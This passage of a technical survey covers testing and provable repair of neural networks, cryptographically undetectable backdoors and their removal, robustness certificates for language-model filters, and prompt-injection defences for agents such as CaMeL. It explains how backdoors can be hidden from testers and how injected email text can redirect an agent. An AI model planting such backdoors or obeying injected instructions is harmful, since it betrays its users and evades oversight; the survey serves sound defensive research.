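Small differences between purifiers are hard to interpret because the tests take so much computation that they are often run on few images. One experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked 100 images and took about 2,000 GPU hours. To limit computation, *Divide and Conquer* (2025) used 512 test images, as Lee and Kim had. With that many images, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about two percentage points.

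The computation required still leads researchers to use weaker tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) attacked its purifier with BPDA because full gradients were too demanding to compute. It also left a competing purifier out of the adaptive test because that purifier was expected to behave like DiffPure.

### What an adequate test must include

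Croce and colleagues made recommendations for testing defences that adapt to each input. Those recommendations and the later findings on diffusion models suggest a minimum standard for such tests.

1. Attack the same network without its correction, using equal effort. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the robustness the correction adds.

2. Attack the whole system with exact gradients wherever possible. If memory or a non-differentiable step prevents this, try several approximations and report the lowest accuracy. An adaptive attack that does worse than an unaware one is probably badly designed.

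3. Reuse attacks from the uncorrected network and from other networks, including the altered images that failed to fool them.

4. Include attacks that see only the predicted class. These can expose a defence that merely hides its gradients or distorts its scores.

5. For a randomised system, average the gradients over enough draws that adding more makes no difference, and test separately with known noise. Report accuracy for one attempt, for repeated attempts and for a majority vote, with clean accuracy under the same rules.

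6. Target the monitor as well as the classifier. For closed-loop control, the error formula suggests searching for changes that alter the class while keeping the autoencoders' errors small. An attack that only fools the classifier may never explore the directions that the controller can't correct.

7. State the number of test images, the statistical uncertainty and the time per prediction. A correction that takes 59 times as long should also beat a static network that uses the same amount of computation.

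Croce and colleagues suggest that a slow defence could still be worthwhile if it added even more computation for the attacker than for the defender. Better software can reduce that advantage. Kassis and colleagues made their attacks up to 41 times faster by purifying many noisy copies in parallel and stopping as soon as an attack succeeded.

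## Repairs that come with a proof

A provable repair changes a model and comes with a proof that the changed model satisfies a stated specification. The proof holds regardless of what an attacker knows, but only for the inputs and behaviour that the specification covers. Closed-loop control and purification come with no guarantee.

### Repair as a linear program

When a network gets a known set of inputs wrong, engineers usually fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on those inputs. Fine-tuning can damage behaviour that was correct, and if it fails, the engineers still don't know whether a repair exists.

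An exact search for better weights is harder than verification. A verifier has to decide whether one network satisfies the specification on every input, whereas an exact repair tool has to find weights that make the network satisfy it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that when the new weights come from a finite grid, the repair problem lies in a class one level above NP. In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) used a general-purpose logic solver for the whole problem and could repair networks with up to a few hundred parameters.

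Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found a much faster method by changing the network's structure. In a ReLU network, each weight both sets the slope of the output and helps determine where neurons switch on. One of their examples computes −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) for positive x, so the output falls until x = 1 and then stays at −1. Changing the second term to ReLU(2x − 1) changes the output's slope on the right but also moves the switching point from 1 to ½. Because changing a weight can move these switching points, the output at a fixed input isn't a linear function of the weight.

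Their decoupled network separates the two effects by keeping two copies of the original. The activation copy never changes and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output using that on-off pattern, and the repair changes the weights in one of its layers. Because the pattern is fixed, the output is linear in the changed weights, and a standard linear program can find the smallest change that meets the specification.

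In the example, the output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Let a and b be the changes to the weights on x in the two neurons, and c the change to the second neuron's constant. The new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c.

The smallest total change is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. If the linear program has no solution, this proves that no change to this layer of the value copy can work, and the engineer can try another layer.

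The repair makes the output jump at x = 1, which cannot happen in an ordinary ReLU network. The output approaches −1.6 just below x = 1 and is about −0.47 just above it, because the second neuron now switches on with a value of 1.13 instead of 0. A tiny change to an input near 1 can therefore move the output by more than 1, so a repair that is provably correct at the listed points can make the network less robust between them.

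### From points to regions

A guarantee for a list of points covers only those points, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also developed a version for whole regions. A ReLU network divides input space into pieces and is linear on each one, and changing only the value copy leaves the boundaries of those pieces in place. On each piece, the output takes its extreme values at the corners, so a repair that is correct at every corner is correct throughout the region.

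Suppose the specification requires the example network's output to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the method checks x = 1 from both sides because the output may jump there. Reducing the first neuron's weight by 0.2 satisfies the specification, with outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at the three corners.

The number of corners grows quickly with the region's dimension. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur could handle lines in large networks and two-dimensional slices in medium-sized ones. The table gives their largest experiments.

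| Network | Parameters | What the guarantee covers | Repair time | Damage to other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs in nine classes | 727,626 | 752 misleading photographs | 8.5 minutes | accuracy on ordinary photographs fell 5.3 points |
| MNIST classifier, middle layer repaired | 88,010 | 100 lines from a clean digit to a foggy one | 11 minutes | accuracy on clean digits fell 2.4 points |
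| MNIST classifier, last layer repaired | 88,010 | the same 100 lines | 18 seconds | accuracy on clean digits fell 5.9 points |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | ten two-dimensional slices | 21 seconds | none on 5,466 test points |

On SqueezeNet, fine-tuning also corrected all 752 photographs, but it took at least 82 minutes and lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points. The comparison slightly favours the provable method, because its 5.3-point drop is for the layer whose repair reduced accuracy least on the same 500 or so validation images.

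Fine-tuning did better on MNIST. With well-chosen settings, it raised accuracy on new foggy digits from 19.5% to 79.5% in 1.6 seconds and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 3.2 points. The provable repairs reached 62.4% and 65.5% on foggy digits. However, one fine-tuning run with a different learning rate left the network's accuracy close to chance. The proof's guarantee covers the 100 specified lines, at every intermediate amount of fog, but doesn't imply better average performance elsewhere.

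The guarantee for the collision-avoidance repair covers only ten flat slices of the five-dimensional region where the safety rule applies, and the slices fill none of that region's volume. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the repaired network on 5,466 further inputs where the original network broke the rule, and it still broke the rule on 290 of them.

### Later methods for editing weights

Later tools edit the weights of an ordinary network, so they don't need the second copy. APRNN, from the same research group, adds linear conditions that fix which neurons are on at each listed input. As long as the new weights satisfy these conditions, the output is linear in those weights, so a linear program can again find the edit.

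Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, extended this approach to whole regions without listing every corner. Their tool, PREPARED, computes bounds on the network's output as a verifier does, but treats the new weights as unknowns in those bounds. It then solves for weights that bring the bounds within the specification. When a network from the verification competition violates a property, PREPARED can produce a version that provably satisfies it within 45 seconds. It has also made chosen predictions robust in CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers and in the language model BERT.

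PREPARED is fast because it replaces an NP-hard problem with an easier one that uses bounds, so it can fail to find an edit even when one exists. Its robustness guarantees cover only neighbourhoods of the inputs it was given. A new photograph outside them needs its own certificate, as it would with an unrepaired network.

Two methods from 2025 enforce other kinds of specification. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* uses interval bounds to remove discrimination for every input in a set around each biased example. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tao and Thakur, introduces ProGrad, which constrains a network's gradients. Engineers often use gradients to produce heat maps of the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, and ProGrad can force these maps to match chosen references.

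| Network | Inputs covered | Time | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1,000 images | 3 hours 51 minutes | 78.3% → 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 200 sentences | 10 minutes | 60.6% → 59.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 200 sentences | 32 minutes | 85.9% → 88.1% |

ProGrad met every constraint in these experiments, while fine-tuning met at most 67%. ProGrad can repair these networks, which are far larger than SqueezeNet, partly because it can limit its edits to the last few layers, so the size of the linear program depends only on those layers. But the guarantee covers only the heat maps for a finite list of inputs and doesn't show that the predictions are right. Tao and Thakur also warn that someone could use the method to tamper with explanations.

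A repair can have strong statistical support without a proof. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited the weights of small networks to remove planted flaws, and all 16 edits worked. In a search of about 20 million further requests per repair, 12 of the repaired networks made no new errors. If those requests were a random sample, the rate of new errors in each of these 12 networks would be below about 0.15 per million with 95% confidence. That may be enough for ordinary use, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Plain fine-tuning also repaired all 18 networks in the study, in about three seconds per run.

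### Reordering the scores

Another way to enforce a rule is to correct a model's output without changing its weights. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) add a final layer that reorders a classifier's scores whenever their order breaks a rule. They call the result an SC-Net. Each rule, which they call a safe-ordering constraint, pairs a condition on the input with a requirement on the order of the scores.

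One rule for the collision-avoidance networks applies when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and approaching at high speed. In that case, the network must not give its highest score to "clear of conflict", the advice to carry on. Suppose it gives "clear of conflict" 5, "weak left" 3, "weak right" 2, "strong left" 1 and "strong right" 0. The added layer checks that the rule applies, finds that the scores break it, and reorders them to comply. For example, it could swap the top two scores, so the advice becomes "weak left".

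The layer keeps the original top class whenever at least one permitted order has that class on top. This property, called transparency, protects accuracy when the rules are consistent with the true label, because the layer then replaces only top classes that were already wrong. If a rule contradicts the label, the layer follows the rule and accuracy can fall. If the rules contradict one another, no order satisfies them all and the layer gives no answer.

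This argument does not depend on the network's weights, so the guarantee applies to a network of any size. The time needed depends on the rules and the number of classes. On three datasets, including the collision-avoidance data and CIFAR-100, the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per run. Checking whether complicated ordering rules are compatible is NP-complete in general, but Leino and colleagues expect slow cases to be rare.

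Nine of the ten safety properties that experts wrote for the collision-avoidance networks are safe-ordering constraints. An SC-Net can enforce each of these over the property's whole five-dimensional region, whereas the weight repair covered only ten slices. The tenth property limits the value of a score, which reordering can't guarantee.

The proof guarantees that the network follows the written rule, not that its advice is correct. In the example, the corrected network would advise "weak left" even if "strong right" were the only turn that avoids a collision, and it would still satisfy the rule. Many safety rules have this limitation because experts can more easily say what a system must never do than what it should do in every case. Training still determines which of the permitted answers the network chooses.

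The layer also has to evaluate the condition on the input it receives. If a faulty sensor reports the other aircraft at 1,400 feet instead of 1,600, this rule no longer applies, and the network may output "clear of conflict" unless another rule forbids it. Conditions are harder to check in photographs. "If there is a pedestrian, don't accelerate" is easy to write, but detecting the pedestrian is the task the network was trained to do. Adversarial robustness can be written as a rule only around images whose correct class is already known. If an attacker has changed a new image, the layer receives only the changed version.

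### Runtime gates and shields

In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) use a verifier to build runtime gates that send some inputs to a repaired version of the network and the rest to the original. They repeatedly split the input region in half and keep the original network wherever the verifier can prove the property. In the small regions that remain, they set the outputs of a few neurons to constants until the proof succeeds.

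The evaluation covered 587 repair tasks on 41 networks for collision avoidance, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Between 94.8% and 98.5% of the repairs succeeded, depending on the dataset, and the average repair took two to seven minutes. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5% of inputs.

Gates can enforce properties that involve the values of scores as well as their order, but each gate needs a proof about the network's behaviour, which is hard to obtain for large networks. An SC-Net doesn't need this proof because its last layer enforces the rule directly. Both methods have the same weakness with new images. Dong and colleagues' robustness repairs cover regions around chosen images, and the original network handles any image outside them.

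Control systems use a related mechanism called a shield, which checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. An SC-Net handles one input at a time, but a shield must also account for later states. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so the shield must start braking the car at least 25 metres before an obstacle.

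A proof about the shield depends on its model of the car and the road. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres and the shield brakes too late. A shield works best where engineers know the physics well and can measure the state directly. It can't detect when a camera system has misclassified a pedestrian as a shadow.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

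All these repairs start from a known fault or a written rule. A buyer with a model from an untrusted supplier may have neither. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but the supplier has planted a backdoor. Writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street" might get a fraudulent return approved, and only the supplier knows which changes work.

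In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. One of their constructions adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless unimportant details of the input contain a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so the backdoor stays hidden from such a tester as long as the signature scheme is secure.

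A tester who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. For one simple type of model, the 2022 paper therefore hides the backdoor in the random weights that training starts from. These weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise, but along a secret direction they bunch into evenly spaced layers. The paper assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from real Gaussian noise. This task is closely related to a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work had shown that solving that problem would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

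These problems concern general lattices. Some encryption standards, such as ML-KEM, use lattices with extra structure, and an attack that exploited only that structure would not directly expose the backdoor. A fast attack on general lattices would remove this reason to believe the backdoor stays hidden. The signature construction could survive such an attack, because some signature schemes don't use lattices.

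Undetectable backdoors also limit what verifiers can do. The 2022 paper shows that an attacker can make a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input but is indistinguishable from a robust one. A sound verifier could never certify the backdoored classifier. If it could efficiently certify the robust one, it would distinguish the two, contradicting the theorem. If the cryptographic assumption holds, there must therefore be robust classifiers that no sound verifier can certify efficiently. Lipschitz networks avoid this obstacle because anyone can check the constraint on their weights. Their certificates rule out triggers smaller than the certified radius, but not larger triggers or wrong answers planted on ordinary inputs.

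### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In a 2024 reply, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The method comes from older work on program self-correction, which obtains a reliable answer by running an unreliable program on several random inputs.

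The introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, so results wrap around at n, but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the corrector picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the two results. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 50, the intermediate results are 87 and 35. Their sum is 122, which wraps around to the correct answer, 22.

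Each of the three calls is wrong with probability 15%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%, and the corrector is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating it with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer reduces the error as far as desired. In the worst case, where the corrector is right only 55% of the time, a majority of 101 votes would be wrong about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 votes less than 0.1% of the time.

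This example assumes that P's errors are scattered at random. An attacker could instead make every sum involving x = 37 wrong, so the call for x + u would always fail. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose questions for machine-learning models so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random draw from the whole population of inputs. A model with good average accuracy must answer most such questions correctly, whichever input the attacker has targeted.

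Randomized smoothing also takes a vote, but only among the model's predictions on noisy copies of the same input. An attacker can corrupt the model's predictions throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the vote gives the wrong answer. The neighbourhood is such a small part of the input space that the model's measured accuracy barely changes.

Spreading the questions out works only if the answers to distant questions determine the answer to the original one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their method works when the true labels are close to a function from one of three classes.

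Any function whose inputs are lists of 1s and −1s can be written as a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the input values. The function is Fourier-heavy if every parity that appears in the sum has a weight above some threshold. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the input values. An accurate model of a Fourier-heavy function must have noticeable weight on the same parities, even if it has a backdoor, so the defender can find them by querying the model. The defender then estimates the weights from independent data and builds a clean model that the supplier's choices barely affect.

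If the correct function is linear, the defender can recover its value at an input x* by picking two random points on a straight line through x*, querying the model at both, and extrapolating to x*. Taking the median of repeated estimates removes the influence of wrong answers. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values, n, but the error does. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, half of all points lie in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. The two points are therefore usually far from x* and close together, which makes the extrapolation sensitive to small errors. To guarantee an answer within ±1 when n = 100, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within ±0.0005 on most inputs.

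A similar method works for polynomial functions, but the error can grow by a factor of around (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of inputs and d is the degree. With ten inputs and degree 2, the factor is about 1,600.

If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method for linear functions makes the error grow more slowly than n and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer in a chosen direction.

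The defender needs no security assumption about the suspect model, because a modest number of labelled examples is enough to measure its average accuracy. The theorems do require that the inputs follow a known distribution and that the labels be close to one of these functions. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs are close to such a function. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

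### What happens when engineers try to remove backdoors

Practical defences work on image classifiers, but without guarantees. Most of them fine-tune the suspect model on clean data, remove neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, or do both. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tests eight such defences in BackdoorBench, a standard test suite. Its main experiment poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set using BadNets, an attack that stamps a small pattern on training images. A defence counted as successful if the trigger worked at most 5% of the time afterwards.

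Benchmarks usually report how much a defence lowers the poisoned model's clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues also ran each defence on a second model, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images and no working backdoor. The second model's drop in clean accuracy shows how much accuracy a user would lose by applying the defence to a model that was clean all along.

| Defence | Backdoor removed | Cost on the poisoned model | Cost on the clean twin |
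|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11 of 11 runs | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| NAD | 11 of 11 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 11 of 11 | −0.2 (a gain) | 1.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 8 of 11 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ANP | 11 of 11 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| SAU | 11 of 11 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| I-BAU | 11 of 11 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| ABL | 11 of 11 | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Most of these defences harm a clean model. Fine-tuning does the least harm, while ABL wrecks the model. ANP looks better here than it would in practice because its strength was chosen by testing with the real trigger. When the strength was set by a rule that didn't use the trigger, the harm to the twin rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

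A training error also made some published estimates of how much backdoor removal harms a model too low. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, the settings never reduced the learning rate, which left the poisoned models undertrained. Fine-tuning then seemed to both remove the backdoor and improve the model. When Xu and colleagues corrected the setting for one of these attacks, WaNet, the average effect of three fine-tuning and pruning defences on the twin changed from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.8. Among 48 defence papers they read in full, two had relied on the faulty results to claim that removal does no harm.

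The high success rates in the table apply only to BadNets. Xu and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD against four attacks whose triggers spread across the whole image. The three defences removed the backdoor in one of 69 attempts. Xu and colleagues could count the failures because they had planted the triggers themselves, whereas a buyer with a suspect model has no trigger to test with.

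## Guarantees for language models and agents

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser. Certificates for image classifiers work poorly for both, so most guarantees for language models cover a filter or a program around the model instead of the model itself.

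### Why image certificates don't carry over

Image certificates assume that an attacker can change each input value by a small amount. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them this way. Inserting a word also makes the text longer, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances between the old and new versions are undefined. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses edit distance, the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

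Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. Adding "not" to "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is a single edit, and a model that gave the same answer to both sentences would be dangerous. A paraphrase can also change nearly every token without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for what matters.

Attackers also have less reason to keep their changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot doesn't care whether the prompt looks strange, and that the added text can be longer than the request.

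Guarantees are also hard to state for language models because "harmful output" has no agreed formal definition, whereas for a classifier it is enough to check whether the answer changes. A chemistry explanation that is harmless to a student may be useful to a poisoner. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, so any guarantee depends on that model's judgments being correct. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such a judge can confidently favour wrong answers on a particular kind of question, and that calibrating its average scores can't rule this out.

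### Attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from multiplying pairs of tokens together and passing the products through softmax.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs to a dot-product self-attention layer. The slope of the layer's output grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no limit. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, c and −c, and the layer is computing its output for the first one, x₁. It weights each token xⱼ in proportion to e^(x₁xⱼ), so at x₁ = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. If x₁ rises slightly, weight moves from −c to c, and the output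 rises with a slope of (2c² + 1)/3. That slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100.

One reply is that real inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model has only finitely many possible inputs, so some finite constant must exist. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports that the known bounds grow with both the length of the text and the size of the values. Kim and colleagues found a version of attention that does have a global constant, by comparing tokens by squared distance instead of multiplying them. Its bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

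Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much these bounds reduce accuracy. They trained a transformer with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. With a Lipschitz constant below 10, it was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match that accuracy, they had to loosen the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

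The true constant of that last network is probably far smaller, because the bound compounds the worst case of every layer. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480. But the certified radius is the margin divided by the proved bound, so a bound of 10²⁶⁴ makes it practically zero. For text, a radius in the space of token values is also useless unless it reaches at least one other token. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

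Verifiers have not closed this gap. The vision-transformer benchmark in the 2025 verification contest uses networks with at most 76,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that its designers deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow, and replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind. Two other benchmarks include transformers in larger networks, but let only four or five input values vary. Llama 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the vision-transformer benchmark. At that scale, according to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing methods certify "wrappers, distributions, tests, or traces" rather than the transformer's worst-case behaviour.

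### Erase-and-check

The simplest text certificate protects a filter that detects harmful prompts. Erase-and-check, a method by Kumar and colleagues, removes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter after each removal. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose the filter recognises a request for instructions on making explosives, but misses it once an attacker adds 15 tokens of gibberish at the end. If d is at least 15, the method will recover the original request, and the filter will flag it. Any harmful prompt that the filter catches unaltered will therefore still be caught after an attacker appends up to d tokens.

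The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. For a 100-token prompt that includes up to 20 added tokens, the method needs 21 runs if they are all at the end, about 1,800 if they form one block anywhere, and more than 10²⁰ if they can be scattered. Kumar and colleagues allowed at most six scattered tokens, which took 28 seconds per prompt with a small, fast filter, compared with 0.3 seconds for two.

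The certified rate is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on 520 prompts. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller model, detected all 120 of its test prompts, which came from the same dataset as its training prompts.

These rates don't fall as d grows. A larger d requires more checks, which take time and give the filter more chances to flag a safe prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts. This acceptance rate is essential for judging the filter, because one that flagged every prompt would have a certified rate of 100%.

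The certificate doesn't cover attackers who reword the request, harmful requests that the filter misses to begin with, or what the language model writes once a prompt has passed the filter.

### Voting over shortened texts

A version of randomized smoothing for text deletes random tokens instead of adding noise. Suppose it deletes each token with a probability of 90%, and 99% of the shortened copies of a review get the label "positive". If an attacker substitutes r tokens, a copy is unaffected when all r of them are deleted, which has a probability of 0.9ʳ. The share of "positive" votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. For six substitutions that is 47 points, which leaves a majority of at least 52%. The guarantee fails at seven substitutions, because the share could then fall below 50%. Similar arguments cover insertions and deletions by the attacker, because deleting tokens can turn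 texts of different lengths into the same shorter text.

The classifier has to recognise the review from a tenth of its words. Long texts remain easier to classify after such deletions than short ones, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length and prove that the certificate still holds. Each text takes 5,000 runs of the classifier. On four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, the average certified radius was over 50% larger than with earlier methods. They also report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That amounts to only about five extra edits, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

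*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports certified accuracies for an earlier method of this type, which uses a fixed deletion rate, on the task of sorting news articles into four topics. The paper also tests a certificate that needs only one run in the certification step instead of roughly 2,000.

| Tokens changed | Full certificate (any edits) | Cheap certificate (insertions only) |
|---|---|---|
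| 0 | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The certificate that needs less computation guarantees only that, on average over future articles, an attacker can get a changed label approved on at most 5% of them. At five insertions it approves only 4.5% of articles, so the guarantee would hold even if every approval were wrong. Even the full certificate covers few articles beyond four edits, and the task is far easier than judging whether a request is dangerous.

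*CluCERT* (2025) replaces random words with similar ones instead of deleting them, which keeps the copies more readable. It too certifies a classifier's label, and only against changes to a few words.

### Weaker guarantees for chatbots

SmoothLLM (2023) applies voting to a chatbot by changing random characters in several copies of a prompt and following the majority of the responses. The formal guarantee in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that an attack stops working once at least k characters of the text the attacker added have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two kinds of attack and found that it rarely holds, because the attacks' success rates fall gradually as more characters change.

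If 80% of altered copies defeat the attack, at least half of ten copies will do so 99% of the time, but if only 50% do, that probability falls to 62%. The paper proposes a certificate based on measured decay rates. This certificate is more realistic but covers only attacks that resemble the ones measured.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim much larger radii in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method hides a random part of the prompt from Llama 3 and takes a vote on whether to refuse. They report a median certified radius of eight changed tokens when 70% of the tokens are visible. But their theorem states a weaker condition than its proof derives, and the radii depend on the weaker condition.

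Suppose one changed token makes the model comply whenever the model sees it. If 70% of the copies contain that token, most copies vote to comply, so the correct radius at this setting is zero. With only 10% of the tokens visible, the argument supports a radius of about six, while the paper reports 28. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge also drops to 34% at that setting. Cheng and colleagues measured a fall in attack success from 84.2% to 1.2%, which doesn't depend on the theorem but is evidence from attacks, not a guarantee.

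*BEAVER* (2025) computes sound bounds on the probability that a model's response to one exact prompt satisfies a rule that a program can check. The method explores possible responses as a tree, one token at a time. Suppose the finished responses that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 72%, those that break it have 20%, and the remaining 8% is unexplored. The true probability then lies between 72% and 80%, and more exploration narrows the range. Changing one word of the prompt requires a new calculation.

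### Limiting what an agent can do

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent that reads an email may follow instructions that a stranger wrote in it, because the language model receives its user's instructions and the email as one stream of tokens. Engineers cannot guarantee how the model will behave on every possible email, but they can limit what the agent is able to do after reading one.

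*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defense that uses two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting.

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
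2. The second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

A hostile sentence in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before any model read the notes. It could still make the second model extract the wrong address. The policy is meant to catch this. The interpreter tracks that the address came from an untrusted source and that the document is private, so it can block the email or ask the user.

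On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The seven-point drop is small compared with the accuracy an image classifier loses through certified training. The two guarantees differ, though, because CaMeL doesn't make either of its language models more robust.

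The guarantee has several limits. An injected sentence can still make the second model write a false summary, which may mislead the user without breaking any policy. Someone has to write the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may stop reading them. Information can also leak indirectly, for example through how often the program repeats a step. Some requests, such as "do what this email asks", can't work if the plan must be complete before the agent reads the email.

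That last limit is severe for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the one before. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the first model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard benchmark. Injected text couldn't add new actions, but a manipulated page could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

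Other systems enforce explicit rules about an agent's actions as they happen. *Vertex-Softmax* lists AgentSpec, RvLLM and ProbGuard as examples. Like the shields that protect control systems, they can reliably enforce a rule such as "never delete a file outside this folder", but they cannot express one such as "never do anything the user would regret".

### Adaptive attacks on defences without guarantees

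Most published defences for language models have no proof of robustness, and their history closely resembles that of image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each. Some of these defences change the prompt, while others retrain the model, filter its inputs or rely on information hidden from the attacker. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Over 500 people also competed to break the defences, and together they beat every one they faced.

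These rates overstate how easily an ordinary user could do the same, because the attackers were skilled and could try many times for each goal. A filter that forces thousands of attempts may also give the operator time to notice. But the original evaluations mostly reused fixed collections of old attacks, so their near-zero rates were weak evidence of how well the defenses would resist a determined attacker.

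CaMeL was not among the 12. If its interpreter is correct, no prompt can add a step to its program. An adaptive attacker would have to exploit something the guarantee doesn't cover, such as false summaries, careless approvals or badly written policies.

Later tests showed partial progress. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, and called this a meaningful risk. An agent that reads thousands of pages a day gives attackers many chances. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are among the strongest filters in commercial use.

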